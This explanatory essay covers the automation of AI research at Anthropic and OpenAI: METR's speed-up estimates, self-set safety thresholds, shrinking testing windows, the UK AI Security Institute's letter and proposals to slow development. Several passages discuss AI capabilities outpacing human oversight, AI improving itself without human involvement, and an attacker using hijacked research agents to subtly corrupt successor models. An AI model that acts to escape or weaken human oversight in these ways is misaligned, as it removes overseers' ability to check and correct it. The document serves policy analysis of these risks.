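OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, this researcher would come up with research questions and run experiments with less human supervision than today's agents need. This target reflects what OpenAI is planning for, not how likely it thinks success is. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also admits it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement.

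Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. His forecast, quoted by thezvi, is that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The index was below 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. If the first value was 1%, a straight line through the two points passes 50% in February 2027 and reaches 100% in February 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same points, which often fits the spread of a new technology, passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, although Anthropic must already know whether the index passed 50% in October.

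Both curves describe work that Claude "leads" while a person still approves the result. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured, so there is no trend in full autonomy to extend. If Claude led all of the research by the end of 2027, Anthropic might still need people to check every part of it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, also compares METR's estimate with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and finds reality several months ahead of it. In the scenario, AI takes over coding first, and each better model then multiplies the pace of research again. A doubled pace at Anthropic fits the early part of the scenario but is weaker evidence for the later part, because agents would then have to choose questions and judge results, which they did badly in the shadow evaluations. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts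 full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

### Revisions after METR's assessment

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's November assessment led some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off to expect it sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

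How much a forecaster should reasonably revise a forecast depends on which of METR's numbers they adopt. Someone who had assumed a factor of 1.2 would have expected three years of progress to take 30 months. Raising the factor to 2 brings the date forward by a year, while raising it to 1.4, METR's estimate for all developers together, brings it forward by only about four months. The larger revision applies to a forecast about Anthropic and assumes that none of the company's recent growth came from catching up with rivals.

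Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly. He argues that people inside the laboratories had been describing the same situation for months, so anyone surprised by the assessment must have made a mistake earlier. But a company about to sell shares benefits if investors think its research is speeding up. METR had no such interest, so it was sensible to wait for its judgement before changing one's view by much.

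### Less time to find mistakes

Faster progress also leaves a laboratory less time to test each model before the model helps to build the next one. A hypothetical laboratory finishes a model every six months and tests it for two months. One month of the testing is computing and analysis, which agents speed up as much as the rest of the research. The other month is spent watching how a small group of people use the model, which agents can't shorten. At twice the pace, a new model arrives every three months and testing takes a month and a half, which is half of the cycle instead of a third. At six times the pace, a new model arrives every month, before the laboratory has finished testing the previous one.

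The laboratory could test several models at once. But to keep up its pace, it would have to either let a model work on its successor before the tests were complete or cut the month of observation.

Some mistakes take much longer than a month to find. In August, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). If AI development moved twice as fast as before, those eleven months would contain almost two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

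People outside the company have even less time. If a company uses each model internally for four months before release, its best model is four months ahead of anything the public can test. When the pace doubles, that four-month lead amounts to eight months of progress at the old rate. According to Inc. Russia, the UK's AI Security Institute warns that governments and independent researchers may learn what the models can do only after a long delay.

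Errors that pass from one model to the next add up faster when there are more generations in a year. If each generation has a 10% chance of carrying a serious unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one in a year is 19% with two generations and 34% with four. Hurried testing would also raise the 10% chance for each generation.

An attacker could also introduce a fault. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that a laboratory's research agents have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Somebody who took control of an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps build. The laboratory would then have to inspect those systems as well as the agent.

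### What faster research could bring

Faster AI research has benefits too, and a slowdown would delay them. AI would become cheaper, since software that is twice as efficient to run can serve twice as many people on the same chips. Science could also speed up. 80,000 Hours cites a mathematical problem that AI helped to settle after 87 years. The gain would be smaller in fields where researchers have to wait for physical experiments. If finding a drug takes two years and testing it on patients takes six, an AI that makes the first step ten times as fast shortens the project from eight years to 6.2.

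Automated safety research is the benefit most relevant to the risks. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants its automated researcher to make progress on alignment as well as on deep learning. Anthropic's agents have already found training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models.

This would keep models safe only if safety research sped up about as much as the rest. If capabilities advance at twice the old rate and safety research at 1.5 times, each step in capability comes with a quarter less safety research than before. A laboratory could make up the difference by giving safety a third more people and compute. But safety research may be harder for agents to speed up, because its most important results are difficult to check, and the ten failures at Anthropic all came with a score. Outsiders also can't see whether Anthropic is moving resources to safety, since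 the company dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its compute.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR reviewed that claim for the models of 15 July and found it plausible that they had crossed it. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably crossed the threshold, though she wasn't speaking for the assessment team.

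METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low. The threshold is an early warning, and a company can double its pace while people still direct the research. AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But NDTV reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that AI might soon be able to.

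Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on what its pace is compared with. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August statement compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR's estimate compares the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. On METR's central figures, the additional help from AI since then has made progress about 1.67 times as fast, which is below the threshold. But if AI had already made the earlier research 20% faster, the total speedup would be 1.67 × 1.2, or about 2.0. Nobody knows whether 20% is right, and in METR's early 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced developers down.

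Even with a better definition, the pace would be hard to measure. METR considers it possible that Anthropic's pace today is 1.3 times the old rate, or 3 times. If the pace doubled every year, it would take more than 14 months to rise from the lower value to the higher, so the company could cross the line many months before or after its best estimate does. The tests are also becoming less useful. Anthropic's best ones had saturated by August, and Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

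A cautious company would therefore act before its central estimate of the speed-up reached two. METR's upper value is 1.5 times its central one. With the same margin, the safeguards should be ready once the central estimate reaches about 1.3. Anthropic had passed that by September, when it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. According to ETV Bharat, the analysis that Sam McCandlish promised is also meant to cover new security measures and where the company stands against its own policy.

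### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's safety thresholds, has a category for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" if, compared with how each OpenAI researcher worked in 2024, it helps them as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. One way for a model to be "Critical" is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

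In a small OpenAI staff poll about a hypothetical choice, all but one of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The "High" definition makes nearly the same comparison, so these researchers in effect rated the internal model as "High" or better.

The gap between OpenAI's two levels is a weakness. A "Critical" model would have to make progress five times as fast, whereas METR's upper value for Anthropic is three. A laboratory could double or triple its pace, and lose half or two-thirds of its time for testing each model, without reaching "Critical" by this measure. Anthropic's threshold of two would give a much earlier warning, though it is hard to measure.

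### Who should see the evidence

Thresholds that companies set and check themselves are of limited use to anyone else. OpenAI argues that society can govern advanced AI democratically only if the public understands how AI drives research inside the laboratories, and that information about risks, incidents and safeguards isn't enough. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

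Knowing where the ideas came from would be especially useful, because the automation share is such a poor measure of uplift. It would also be the hardest information to report. When OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind its recent models, they had to rely on memory. Laboratories could start by recording the source of ideas during a project.

Voluntary reports have revealed a good deal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomed the 186 pages that Anthropic published in August because they contained alarming information the company didn't have to disclose. His approval depends on the assumption that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst. Outside review can help test that assumption. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and expected the company to change the public version in line with its review.

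McCandlish is probably right that rivals could use the details to go faster if everything were published. Several proposals would instead show the evidence to a smaller group. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside the leading laboratories, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi suggested that it ask for the full METR report. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

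An invited evaluator depends on the company's goodwill. A legislature or regulator with the power to demand documents doesn't, but it needs staff who can interpret them. METR's team changed its mind about Anthropic's bottlenecks several times, even with the company's experts there to help.

### The letter to the prime minister

The UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff test frontier models, told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter of 30 November that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It added that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows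 they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

The letter does not independently confirm that AI research is speeding up. The institute says this remains highly uncertain, and many of its figures are ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published about themselves. The institute's own tests add evidence of faster progress in one field, cybersecurity, but do not show the cause. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Annual growth therefore rose from 2.8-fold to more than fivefold. The warning about safety techniques does not depend on acceleration, because evidence about those techniques would be missing even if progress were steady.

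Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a compact when Britain leads the group in 2027. Under his principles, people could tell when AI goes wrong and step in, and AI would serve purposes such as science and medicine. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how they manage those risks. None of these principles limits how fast companies may develop AI. At METR's central estimate, a laboratory like Anthropic would make two years' worth of progress before the leaders meet in November 2027. Burnham says that the world can't wait for the summit.

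The institute, usually known as AISI, may be able to act sooner. In October it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. Inc. Russia reports that AISI plans to publish draft standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, transparency about automated research and managing risk. The standards will be voluntary, so they will help most with companies that already want to comply.

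### Slowing down

In an essay on 12 September, while METR was still collecting its data at Anthropic, Amodei urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

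Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown, but some good objections to a slowdown don't depend on Nvidia's interests. A voluntary slowdown binds only the companies that join. If Anthropic returned to its old pace for a year and an equally advanced rival continued at twice that pace, the rival would finish a year's worth of progress ahead. If the rival took less care, the slowdown could make the most capable models less safe. This is a strong argument against one company slowing down alone, but a weaker one against an agreement among all the leading developers, provided they can check each other's compliance.

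Verifying a slowdown would be difficult at present. If a company cut its pace from twice the old rate to 1.5 times, an evaluator with METR's margin of uncertainty couldn't be sure that anything had changed. Some of the details that might narrow that margin are ones Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish. Limits on the size of training runs would be easier to check, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, so such limits would address a different source of progress.

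Companies could also restrict how much their researchers use AI. By METR's central figures, if Anthropic went back to the level of AI help it had before October 2025, its pace would fall from 2 to 1.2 times the old rate. Three years of progress would then take 30 months instead of 18. A laboratory that did this would give up most of its recent gain in speed, along with any help agents provide in safety research.

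### What OpenAI's restrictions changed

OpenAI tried something much narrower in August, when it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, most of the GPUs freed from Astra-class models went to other models, so total GPU use fell by only about 2%.

How much the restriction slowed OpenAI's progress depends on how much more an hour of GPU time was worth on Astra than on other models. If the hour was worth the same on any model, the restriction reduced the value of this work by about 2%. If it was worth twice as much on Astra, the loss was 14%, and if five times as much, 31%. OpenAI hasn't published a figure that would show which estimate is closest.

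The restriction still limited work on a possibly dangerous model until better controls were in place, as intended. But it did little to slow AI development as a whole, because training continued on the other models, some of which can also help with research.

In July, by contrast, total compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply when OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments. The company couldn't move the training runs to another model, because its other models depended on the same service. Some of the chips may have gone to other kinds of work, which OpenAI's figures for reinforcement learning don't cover. Even so, the two months suggest that a rule meant to slow a laboratory has to apply to something all its models need. A rule for a single company would have the same weakness as a rule for a single model, because customers, researchers and rented chips can move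 to a competitor.
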